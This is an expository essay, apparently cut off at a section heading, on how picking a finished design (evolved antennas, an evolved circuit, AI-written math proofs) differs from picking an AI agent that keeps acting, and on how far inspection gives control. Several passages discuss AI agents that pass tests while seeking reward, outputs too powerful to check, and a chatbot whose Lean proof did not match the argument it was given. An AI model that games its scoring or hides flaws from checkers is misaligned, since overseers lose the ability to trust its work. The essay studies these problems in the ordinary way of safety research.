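# Choosing a finished design and choosing an agent that keeps acting

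## Two kinds of choice

People often use a process to produce many results they could not make by hand, then keep the ones they like. Breeders do this with animals, engineers with computer programs that generate shapes, and AI companies with the systems they train. The chooser's control over what happens afterwards varies widely, depending largely on what kind of thing she is choosing.

Suppose an engineer needs an antenna for a small satellite. A program generates a hundred bent-wire shapes, she measures how well each sends and receives at the frequencies the mission needs, and she picks one. (NASA engineers evolved antennas by computer for three satellites launched in 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*.) Now suppose a purchasing manager needs software to run her company's buying. A developer gives her a hundred trained software agents, she runs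 each on 500 purchasing tasks from last year's records, and she picks the one that saved the most money.

The engineer and the manager each tested a hundred options and discarded ninety-nine. The engineer measured the same antenna that will fly, and its shape, together with the laws of physics, fixes how it will radiate. The manager's agent, however, has not bought anything yet. Next March a supplier may offer a steep discount in return for a three-year contract, or go bankrupt while holding the company's deposit, and the agent will respond somehow. None of the 500 tasks contained such an offer, and the manager had no view about it when she chose the agent.

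### The terms

A *candidate* is one of the available options, such as a wire shape or a trained agent. *Selection* means picking one or more candidates by some criterion, such as signal strength or money saved, and discarding the rest. The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates. The engineer's generator is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that copies its better designs with small random changes over many rounds. The manager's generator is a training run at a software firm. A herd of breeding cattle or another AI system could also be a generator.

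*Inspection* is any way of finding out a candidate's properties before use, including measuring, testing, reading and proving. The engineer does this in a test chamber, and the manager does it by replaying old purchases. She could also try to read the agent itself, though with current AI systems that mostly means reading a very long list of numbers.

A *finished design* is a candidate whose relevant properties already hold when it is chosen, so the chooser could in principle examine them at that point. The antenna is an example. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. For example, a purchasing policy might be to order paper from the cheapest approved supplier when the stock falls below two weeks' use. The rule may also depend on the whole history so far, so that a supplier who has delivered late twice gets no third order. An *agent* is a system that carries out a policy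 over time. Its actions may change the situations it meets later, and its later actions depend on those situations. If the purchasing agent moves all the paper orders to one firm, the other firms may have stopped offering quotes by the following year.

*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) summarizes the definition of an agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook as a system that can perceive its environment and act in pursuit of certain goals. For the manager's problem, the goals matter less than the fact that the agent keeps acting over time. A purchasing agent that followed a long rulebook and had no goals would still face the three-year offer without her.

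The purchasing agent's neural network is also a finished design, in that its file no longer changes and anyone with access can copy and inspect it. But the manager cares about orders, prices and contracts, which depend on both the file and events that have not happened yet. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* draws a related distinction while discussing how biologists explain mechanisms. An electric fan runs through a predictable sequence fixed by its own static structure, and a human operator supplies whatever control it needs from outside. An open-ended controller has no fixed relation between input and output, and people rely on it to select whatever intervention is appropriate. The distinction fits AI imperfectly, since a network that has stopped learning does have a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, at least if one counts the whole history as the input. It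 still applies to how people use the two things, since they buy a fan for something it does and take on a purchasing agent to do whatever turns out to be suitable.

*Delegation* is giving another person or agent the power to make decisions one has not made oneself. If the agent answers the three-year offer, the manager has delegated that answer, even if she did not think of choosing the agent as delegating. Nyholm notes that people already talk this way about self-driving cars when they say that the person in the car "hands over" control of the driving, and so gives it up.

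### What it means to control something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined *control* in the third chapter of *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. By his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants.

The most important word in the definition is "whichever". A driver controls a car because she can make it go left, right or straight on, whichever she wants. A tram passenger doesn't control the tram, even if it happens to go where she wants. "Normal" limits which states count, so a driver can control a car even though she can't make it fly. "Can" makes control a standing ability, which the driver keeps on an empty straight road while she barely touches the wheel. The definition also allows for degrees, since A has less control over B if A wants B to be in a state that B could be in but A has no means of getting it there.

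Joshua Shepherd, in *The contours of control*, proposes a way to measure degrees of control. Roughly, a person's control over carrying out an intention is her success rate across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which she has the intention and tries to act on it. That rate depends heavily on which circumstances are selected. The success rate over last year's purchasing records is a different number from the success rate over next year's market, and the manager had only the first when she chose.

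A definition of the form "A controls B" must also specify B. If B is the shape of the wire on the satellite, the engineer controls it, within the hundred shapes on offer. If B is the software that does the company's buying, the manager controls it just as fully. If B is what the company buys next year, she can still install any of the hundred agents, but it is not obvious that she can get whichever purchases she wants by doing so.

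The manager's pick of an agent is a cause of all its purchases, but it does not follow that she controls them. In a lecture at Amherst College, Dennett (2019) warned against inferring control from causation. Someone who fires a cannon causes the ball's whole flight but cannot turn it in the air, whereas a pilot with a remote control can turn her aircraft. Samuel Ratnam's essay *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, which draws on Dennett's lecture, compares a remote-controlled drone with one whose on-board circuitry determines, at least to some extent, what it does. The manager is like someone who launches the autonomous drone. Picking another agent would have led to different orders, but there may have been no agent she could pick that would have produced the orders she wanted.

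The engineer cannot bend her antenna once it is in orbit, though, so the inability to make later corrections cannot be the whole difference between the two cases. A gunner who knows the charge, the angle and the wind can put the ball where she likes by arranging everything before she fires. Broadly, then, there are two ways to get B into the state one wants. One can know the candidates well enough to pick the one that will lead there, or one can keep some way to make corrections afterwards. A single choice by itself allows only the first.

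*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from goals rather than from control *over* something. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody who plays fair controls whether she wins the lottery, because no fair method wins reliably. A manager whose only goal is never to run out of paper could be in control without directing any of the orders, as long as the agent she picked reliably keeps the shelves full. By Dennett's standard, she would also need to be able to get other outcomes if she wanted them.

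The two accounts are closer than they appear here, because Chin and colleagues also require that whoever is in control can keep setting and resetting goals. If the manager decides in June that she would rather buy from local firms, she will find out then whether she can change what the agent does. Still, Dennett's version is more useful for comparing choices, because it separates getting a good result from being able to get the result one wants. A lucky pick gives the manager a good result but not necessarily that ability. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a person or group and to a level, which Dennett's short formula leaves implicit. The company may keep control of its total spending while nobody in it controls which suppliers get the money.

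Between full control and none there is a lot of room, and Nyholm gives some vocabulary for it. Control can be direct, as when one turns a steering wheel, or indirect, as when one tells a chauffeur where to go. It can be more or less robust: a skilled driver keeps it in bad weather and when tired. It also has several dimensions, among them

- whether the thing tracks one's values, wishes or instructions
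- whether, and in how much detail, one understands it
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily
- whether one can change, update or stop it.

The manager may have much more of some of these than others. She might see every order the agent places and be able to switch it off within a minute, but have almost no idea why it chooses one supplier over another. Choosing the agent well can help with the first two items on the list. The other three depend mostly on what she sets up around the agent and maintains after choosing it.

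### How developers make and choose AI models

The purchasing agents' behaviour comes from training, not from rules that someone wrote line by line. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training starts from weights that do nothing useful. The network receives an input and produces an output, a scoring rule grades the output, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, where the score reflects how well it predicts the next fragment. Later rounds score it on answering questions and carrying out tasks, which for the manager's agents would include placing orders.

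In symbols, write $\pi$ for the policy that a given set of weights produces, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the situations in the training sample, and $s(x, \pi(x))$ for the score of what the policy does in situation $x$. Training looks for weights that make the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, \pi(x_i))$$

high. Situations outside the sample do not appear in the sum. They can still influence nothing and matter later, as the three-year offer does.

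Training is selection in a slightly loose sense, because it moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one that should score better, rather than comparing a hundred complete networks. Selection in the ordinary sense comes afterwards. The developer usually has several versions of a model, saved at different stages of training or trained with different data and settings, and tests them to decide which one to release. The manager who picks from the hundred agents then makes another selection of the same kind. At every stage the criterion is behaviour in a sample of situations, and the result is a whole policy, with an action for every situation the system can register.

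Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its behavioral selection model on this feature of training. The model is meant to predict which "cognitive patterns" (roughly, the habits of thought or motives behind behaviour) an AI system will end up with. Selection favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to form in the first place, which acts like a prior probability in Bayesian reasoning. In the purchasing case, an agent that seeks low prices and an agent that seeks whatever the scoring rule rewards might place identical orders in all 500 tasks, and so get the same mark on the manager's test.

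The phrase "selection versus control" also refers to a different distinction, between two kinds of optimisation process. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) contrasts a search that can try out many options and output the best with something like a heat-seeking missile, which travels a single path and has to choose each step well. Picking an antenna and picking a purchasing agent are both selection in Demski's sense, but they differ in how much the chooser controls by picking. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because an example of selection in Demski's sense can also involve a finished design. The forum post *Control vs Selection*, for instance, illustrates selection with someone who compares several blueprints for a house and builds only the favourite.

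The engineer and the manager each decide which candidate goes into use. The open question is when that choice also determines the outcome, rather than only who will determine it.

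## How choosing a finished design gives control

Picking a finished design determines the outcome when four things are true:

1. The candidates include what the chooser wants.
2. Inspection reveals the properties that matter to her.
3. Those properties persist in use.
4. She may reject every candidate.

Each of these is a matter of degree. A chooser who lacks one of them may still get a good antenna, but she can't count on getting whichever antenna she wants, which Dennett's definition of control requires.

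### Pictures bred by eye

Pictures are the purest case, because someone who wants a picture to look at cares about little except how it looks. Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, compares his picture-breeding website to the "biomorphs" in *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 book on evolution. Dawkins's program draws a line, splits it into two branches, splits each branch again, and so on. Nine numbers, which he called genes, set things like the angle of the branches and how often the splitting repeats. The program then makes several children from the current figure, each with one gene raised or lowered by one, and a person picks one to be the next parent.

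Anyone who picks a biomorph to hang on a wall has seen all of it, and it will look the same next year. Getting a particular biomorph is harder. Dawkins expected trees and was delighted when figures like insects appeared, but his program did not yet record genes, so he lost the insects when he switched the computer off. He knew his starting genes and had pictures of every stage, but he still had to search for a long time to find the insects again. The line of descent he eventually printed runs from a single dot to the insects in 29 generations, and by a rough count more than ten billion combinations of gene values lie within 29 steps of the dot.

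Dawkins could choose any figure in the current litter, but not every figure the program was able to draw. The first insects were a good result he had not aimed for. Once he changed the program to store the genes, he could call up any recorded figure.

Picbreeder works on the same principle with richer pictures. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, explain, each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that gives every point a colour:

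$$f(x, y, d) = (\text{hue}, \text{saturation}, \text{brightness})$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the point's coordinates and $d$ is its distance from the centre. The site shows 15 pictures, and the user selects between one and 14 of them. The program then mates and mutates the networks that produced the selected pictures to make the next 15.

There are about $9.5 \times 10^{1{,}444{,}943}$ possible colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, and almost all of them are noise. Picbreeder's functions tend to produce symmetry and repetition, which helps, but pictures from randomly evolved networks still don't look like anything in particular. A user who wants a dog has little chance of finding one in the first 15 pictures she sees. People usually tire of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations, and only 2% of Picbreeder's 763 top-rated pictures took that few. Picbreeder lets users continue from one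 another's pictures, so the average published picture has about 151 generations behind it. The pictures a user can reach therefore depend a good deal on what earlier users chose.

How much control a person has also depends on whether she chooses alone. Secretan and colleagues describe an earlier website, the Living Image Project, where each generation required 300 votes from the public. It got through 25 generations in 14 months. The voters as a group chose every parent, but no single voter could steer the pictures, and because voters had no way to coordinate, the pictures rarely moved towards anything recognizable.

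People can also choose a picture as a parent for new pictures, but looking at it reveals much less about its value as a parent than about its value as a finished picture. Its children inherit its network or genes, which the viewer normally doesn't see. On Picbreeder, top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures overall, but most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents.

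### Who makes the list, and whether one can refuse it

With most products, other people narrow the options before the chooser sees them. Bamford (2010), in *Representational and Realised Design*, gives the example of Australia's building code, which specifies the acceptable combinations of height and depth for steps in public stairways. Architects design within the code, so a client never sees the steeper stairs. An architect may also refuse to consider PVC pipe because she thinks its manufacture harms the environment. The architect and the people who wrote the code therefore control which designs the client can choose from, and the client controls only the final choice.

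Bamford adds that architects seldom prepare several complete designs. Jørn Utzon, for example, did not draw three designs for the Sydney Opera House and let someone choose. Architects mostly narrow what Bamford calls a solution field, a loosely bounded range of possibilities. An architect who decides on an L-shaped house over a C-shaped one has ruled out every C-shaped house before drawing any. A client who takes part at that stage can have more control than one who chooses among five finished plans, because she influences what the plans will contain.

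If the designs on the list are all bad, the chooser needs to be able to refuse them all. Bamford describes a hospital ward for premature babies that looked and ran like a laboratory. If the hospital decides to extend the ward and nobody questions the existing arrangement, the instructions to the architect will presuppose another laboratory. Suppose five architects then submit plans, and a board member wonders whether the babies would do better in something more like a nursery. If she has to pick one of the five, the best she can do is choose the plan least like a laboratory. To get a nursery, she has to send all five back and rewrite the instructions. Picbreeder's client program handles a milder version of the problem with a Redo button, which regenerates the current generation, and a Back button, which returns the user to an earlier one.

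Permission to refuse is of little use to someone who can't accept the consequences of refusing. For example, if the ward has to open in a month, the board will probably take the best of the five laboratories.

### The antenna that NASA evolved

Engineers on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission had more at stake than Picbreeder's users. Their three satellites, launched in 2006, needed antennas to communicate with the ground on X-band, a range of microwave frequencies.

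Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms to design the antennas. One encoded an antenna as a tree of instructions for building it, so changing an early instruction could alter much of what followed. The other encoded it as a list of real numbers, and a mutation slightly changed some of them. The engineers had already chosen a single wire as the basic form, so neither algorithm could have produced a dish, even if a dish would have worked well.

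Each algorithm had its own fitness function, a formula that turned a candidate's performance into a score. For an antenna, the score typically rises with signal strength in the directions where ground stations will be, and falls as more power reflects back into the transmitter. Jason Lohn explained to SpaceNews, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have." The program began with random shapes and took about 10 hours to produce the first design.

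Every candidate so far was a shape in a simulator. Bamford distinguishes a representational design, such as a drawing or a model, from a realised design, which is the built thing. Someone who chooses a drawing judges it in a "hypothetical environment" made up of her beliefs about the world. Bamford takes the phrase from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who used the tapered tail of old racing cars as an example. Designers chose the tail because they believed it reduced drag, but on the track it didn't. They could see the tail's shape but not whether it reduced drag.

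A simulator is also a hypothetical environment, though usually a much better one than a designer's unaided beliefs. Searching with it adds a risk, because a program that scores thousands of shapes and keeps the best will tend to keep shapes the simulator overrates as well as good ones. The engineers dealt with this by building and testing the best antenna from each algorithm. According to Hornby and colleagues, both outperformed an antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. NASA could have fallen back on the contractor's antenna if both evolved ones had performed poorly.

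Then the mission changed the satellites' orbit. The new orbit put the ground stations in different directions, so the antennas had to meet different requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the news came during flight-qualification testing, in which engineers check that hardware is fit for launch and for space. The measurements of the two antennas were still correct, but they no longer showed whether the antennas met the mission's needs. The engineers adjusted the fitness functions, left most of the algorithms alone and ran the search again. SpaceNews reported that the redesign took less than a month.

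The engineers kept control when the orbit changed before launch because they could still reject the antennas they had chosen and easily produce new candidates. If the orbit had changed after launch, they would have known accurately how poorly the old antennas suited it but been unable to replace them.

### Choosing without understanding

No one ever needed to know why one crooked wire worked better than another. Nyholm counts understanding as one dimension of control, and by that standard the engineers had somewhat less control than the designer of a conventional antenna. But they were probably just as able to get the antenna they wanted.

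Understanding why the antenna's shape worked would have helped the engineers in two ways. They could have altered the shape by hand when the requirements changed, but they reran the search instead. They could also have predicted how the antenna would behave in untested conditions, but a simulator could do that for them. Although they couldn't explain the particular shape, they knew its performance depended on the laws of electromagnetism, which apply to every piece of wire, and a simulator that applies those laws can calculate how any given shape will radiate.

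That knowledge matters more than the explanation. Without it, a chooser can measure a finished design thoroughly and still be wrong about how it will behave elsewhere.

### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes such a design. Thompson wanted an electronic circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells that software can configure. This chip had 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits specified what the 100 cells did and how they connected to their neighbours.

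A clock to time the tones would have made the task trivial, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from fast parts. Many people told him it couldn't work.

He started with 50 random strings and tested each on the real chip, without any simulation. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. If $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts, then the score was proportional to

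$$\left| k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \right|$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are almost equal, but Thompson needed them. Without them, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a few undeserved points, and the search got stuck on such circuits. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so scores did not suffer when, partway through the run, the best circuits switched from giving a high output for the low tone to giving a high output for the high tone. Either arrangement suited Thompson, but someone who wanted a particular one would have had to include that in the score.

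After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, Thompson had a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. He then tested which cells it needed by forcing cells to a constant output and checking whether performance fell. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet forcing one of them to a constant value badly damaged performance. Thompson suggests that such cells may influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who tidied the circuit by following its wiring diagram would have removed these cells and broken the circuit.

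So the diagram left out something important. Testing on the real chip covered it, but only for the region of that chip and the temperatures used in the tests. When Thompson loaded the same design into a different region of the same chip, its fitness dropped by about 7%. During evolution the chip's case had been at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When he warmed it to 43 °C, its output for the high tone was no longer steady, and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the same happened with the low tone.

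The 1,800-bit string was identical in all these trials, so by any ordinary standard it was a finished design. But the performance Thompson wanted depended on both the string and its surroundings. If $q(c, e)$ is how well candidate $c$ performs in surroundings $e$, then his score measured $q(c, e_0)$, where $e_0$ was one corner of one chip on a desk in Sussex. Anyone selling the circuit would need $q(c, e)$ to be high for every chip and room a customer might use. Testing in $e_0$ alone shows this only if $q$ doesn't change much as $e$ varies.

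Evolved hardware is especially prone to this problem. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* points out that circuits evolved on real hardware can exploit constant features of their environment that the experimenter never specified. A search tends to use whatever raises the score, and a feature that never varies during testing can contribute to the score without anyone noticing.

Conventional designers limit the problem in advance by dividing a system into parts small enough to understand and restricting how the parts may interact. In most digital chips, for example, a clock makes the cells wait until their signals have settled, so small differences in speed between two chips don't affect the answer. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, describe evolution as free of many of these constraints and acknowledge that this freedom has drawbacks. The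 constraints leave some of the silicon's abilities unused, and Thompson thought his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need. But they also reduce the number of conditions around the chip that can affect how it works.

In this case, Thompson could repair the damage by testing the candidates where they would run and choosing again. When the best design's performance fell by 7% in its new location, another of the 50 candidates scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population recovered perfect performance. He also planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward those that worked on all of them. He did not claim this was certain to work, because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

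Partial analysis can also reduce concern about a particular risk. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then abruptly change their behaviour, even though their surroundings stay the same. A five-second test would miss that. Although nobody had worked out how Thompson's circuit measured time, later probing showed that every high half-cycle of the input returns its gates to the same fixed state, which makes a delayed failure of this kind very unlikely.

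### Every bridge meets the unexpected

One could object that every design has this problem. No engineer foresees everything that will happen to a bridge, which may have to carry a marathon or a herd of cattle, or withstand the hottest summer on record. If unforeseen conditions undermine control, then it seems nobody controls any design, and the contrast between the antenna and the purchasing agent largely disappears.

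But the engineer doesn't need to foresee the marathon. For most purposes, the bridge responds to how much weight is on it and where. Take a footbridge 100 metres long and four metres wide. A dense crowd weighs about half a tonne per square metre, so the deck might have to carry 200 tonnes. If the engineer designs it to carry 400, she has a safety factor of two:

$$\frac{\text{load it can carry}}{\text{largest load expected}} = \frac{400}{200} = 2$$

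More weight generally means more stress, so a deck that can take the heaviest crowd can also take the lighter ones, whoever is in them and whatever they came for. One calculation covers an enormous number of events that the engineer never imagined. Heat is similar. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths for each degree, so over a range of 60 °C the deck grows and shrinks by

$$100 \text{ m} \times 0.000012 \times 60 = 0.072 \text{ m}$$

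or about seven centimetres. If she leaves a gap of ten, she need not predict the summer.

She has reduced $e$ to a few measurable quantities and knows which of their values are worst, so she can check $q(c, e)$ at those values and infer the rest. Thompson's measurements let him do something similar for temperature, once he knew that it mattered, but not for the patch of silicon, because he had no scale for comparing patches and could not tell which would be worst.

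Margins fail when the list of quantities is incomplete. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind much weaker than the steady wind its designers had allowed for. They had calculated how hard the wind would push, but not how it could set the deck twisting, and extra strength against a steady push was of little use against twisting. So the objection is right that control over a finished design is never complete and depends on knowledge the chooser may wrongly think she has. For some finished designs, the relevant properties are too hard to judge even under ideal conditions.

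The bridge and the purchasing agent still differ. After Tacoma, engineers could add twisting to the list and test models of new bridges in wind tunnels, and the list remained short. The manager who wants a comparable margin for her agent would have to define what makes a supplier's offer twice as bad as the worst one she expects. She would also need some reason to think that an agent that handles that offer well will handle all the milder ones well too. An agent could turn down an outrageous three-year contract but accept a slightly unfavourable one that costs the company more.

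## Finished designs that inspection cannot judge

A can of tuna is a finished design because the fish won't change between the shop and the kitchen, but a shopper can't taste it before buying it. In "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can discover before they pay from qualities they discover only through use. A dress is mostly a *search good*, because the buyer can try it on in the shop. Canned tuna is an *experience good*, because the buyer has to buy and eat a few brands to learn which she likes.

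Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category of *credence goods* in "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973). Removing a patient's appendix is an example. Her recovery will be much the same whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so even having the operation doesn't tell her whether she needed it. A pathologist could examine the appendix for her, but then she has to trust the pathologist.

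One product can have qualities of every kind, as a can of tuna does. The shopper sees the size of the can, so she can get a large one by choosing it. She learns the taste at dinner, so she can find a good tuna after a few disappointing dinners, provided that each brand stays the same. She never learns how much mercury was in the fish, so she could buy a can every week for thirty years without getting any better at choosing tuna low in mercury.

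### Yudkowsky's objection

A bad can of tuna costs one dinner. Some writers on AI worry about products that nobody can afford to get wrong even once. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and item 30 of the list attacks an apparently cautious plan. Under the plan, people have a powerful AI system produce something, check it, and use it only if it passes. The outputs at issue are "pivotal" ones, meaning roughly that they would change the world enough to stop anyone else's AI from causing a catastrophe. The argument goes roughly as follows:

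1. If people already knew how to do the pivotal thing, they could do it without the AI. So the output must draw on something that the AI has worked out and they haven't.
2. People who lack that knowledge can't work out all the results of acting on the output.
3. If people can foresee every effect of a system's plans, the system is much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't foresee every effect even of a plan from a human who was as clever as they are and wanted to fool them.

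Yudkowsky concludes that no pivotal output is one that people could check first and then safely use.

The second premise doesn't always follow from the first, because people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have found. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed pair takes a split second. NASA's engineers likewise didn't know which crooked wire would work until the program proposed one and they measured it.

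Yudkowsky can still defend himself by pointing to the word "all" in the second premise. Someone who asks for two prime factors only needs them to multiply to the right number, but someone who asks for a plan to rebuild a country's electricity grid cares about nearly everything the plan would do, including effects she hasn't thought of. So the objection is strong against outputs with wide effects but weak against outputs with one or two relevant properties. The premises don't settle whether an output with so few relevant properties could ever be pivotal.

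### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that the claim was probably wrong and much too confident. He thought it clashed with practical experience of research and development, where he said checking is far easier than producing in almost every field. The outputs he had in mind included contributions to AI safety research. When a reader asked for examples, he gave several, including that testing a new computer chip is much easier than building it.

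John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued the same year that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one. He suspected that the opposite intuition comes from thinking about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Someone who generalises from NP is starting with problems that are easy to check by definition.

His main counterexample involves computer programs that halt, or eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but it can be extremely hard to tell whether somebody else's program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer for every program. In 1990, for example, nobody knew whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would ever halt, because Andrew Wiles hadn't yet proved the theorem.

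A chooser who receives the Fermat program can send it back and ask for one that more obviously halts. She only needs a way to recognise enough good programs, not a way to judge every program. She will reject some programs that halt, but that may be acceptable.

This reply works when she can say what would make a candidate easy to check. But suppose a shop buys payment software from a contractor and wants it to have no security holes. The owner can ask for short, tidy code, but tidy code can still have a hole, and defining precisely what counts as one could take as much work as writing the software. A dishonest contractor can also put the hole wherever he expects her not to look, so her inspection has to work on any code he might send.

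Christiano's and Wentworth's examples involve different kinds of property. Timing a chip can show that it is fast, but showing that a program never leaks a card number requires ruling out a leak on every possible input, which no number of successful trials can do. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes mostly from how easy each of them thinks checking is. He says that if he assumed checking was generally easy, his views would mostly match Christiano's.

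### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can establish a claim about every case, even infinitely many cases, by proving it. But an expert has to check an ordinary written proof by following the argument. OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of that work. A computer can check a proof written in Lean and reject any step that doesn't follow. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, one can trust a proof that passes as long as someone has formalised the problem correctly, that is, translated the question into Lean without changing its meaning.

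On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was releasing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean versions could contain issues and promised to fix them quickly.

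OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the original problems.

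That confirmation can be much easier than reading the proof. One manuscript claims to prove that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper has 199 pages, but a mathematician who knows Lean can quickly read its formal statement, which has nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues think such a statement leaves little room for rigging.

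Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported on 19 October 2026 that human experts had also unpacked the proof. Three days later, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed that a second manuscript, which proves a weaker version, was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

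Most of the manuscripts had no such readers at first. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. The new one came with a Lean certificate, but she found much of the written version unclear and thought it read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

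### What a Lean certificate covers

The written version may also be wrong even when the certificate is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

and suppose someone wants to prove that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave a chatbot, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof that factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That can't be right, because at $x = 0$ it gives $-1$, whereas $p(0) = 1$. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and the certificate is sound, but anyone who took the certificate as a check on the written argument would now believe a false factorisation.

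Bastounis and colleagues found less elementary mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced that proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. In one mismatch, a written estimate uses four more derivatives of a function than the result it bounds, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

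Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than Turing's halting problem. Like Turing's result, this applies to methods that must work in every case. A mathematician can still compare one nine-line statement with the problem she has in mind.

Whether a manuscript is safe to choose therefore depends on who is choosing and why, even though all manuscripts are equally static. A mathematician who only needs the theorem for a proof of her own can treat a manuscript with a Lean certificate as a search good, because she can confirm that the theorem is proved by reading the formal statement and running the checker. If she wants to learn the method, the manuscript is closer to an experience good, because she has to work through it for weeks before she finds out what it has taught her. For a science journalist, a manuscript without a certificate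 is a credence good.

The results also count against part of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI system worked out things that mathematicians didn't know, and the mathematicians could check some of these results before relying on them. The step from his first premise to his second therefore fails in a demanding field. His conclusion survives because it concerns only pivotal outputs. The truth of a theorem is unusually easy to specify, since a few lines can state exactly what the user wants. Nobody has a similarly short and exact statement of what would make a new electricity grid good for the people who live with it.

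### Three ways for inspection to fail

Consider a woman who is buying a house.

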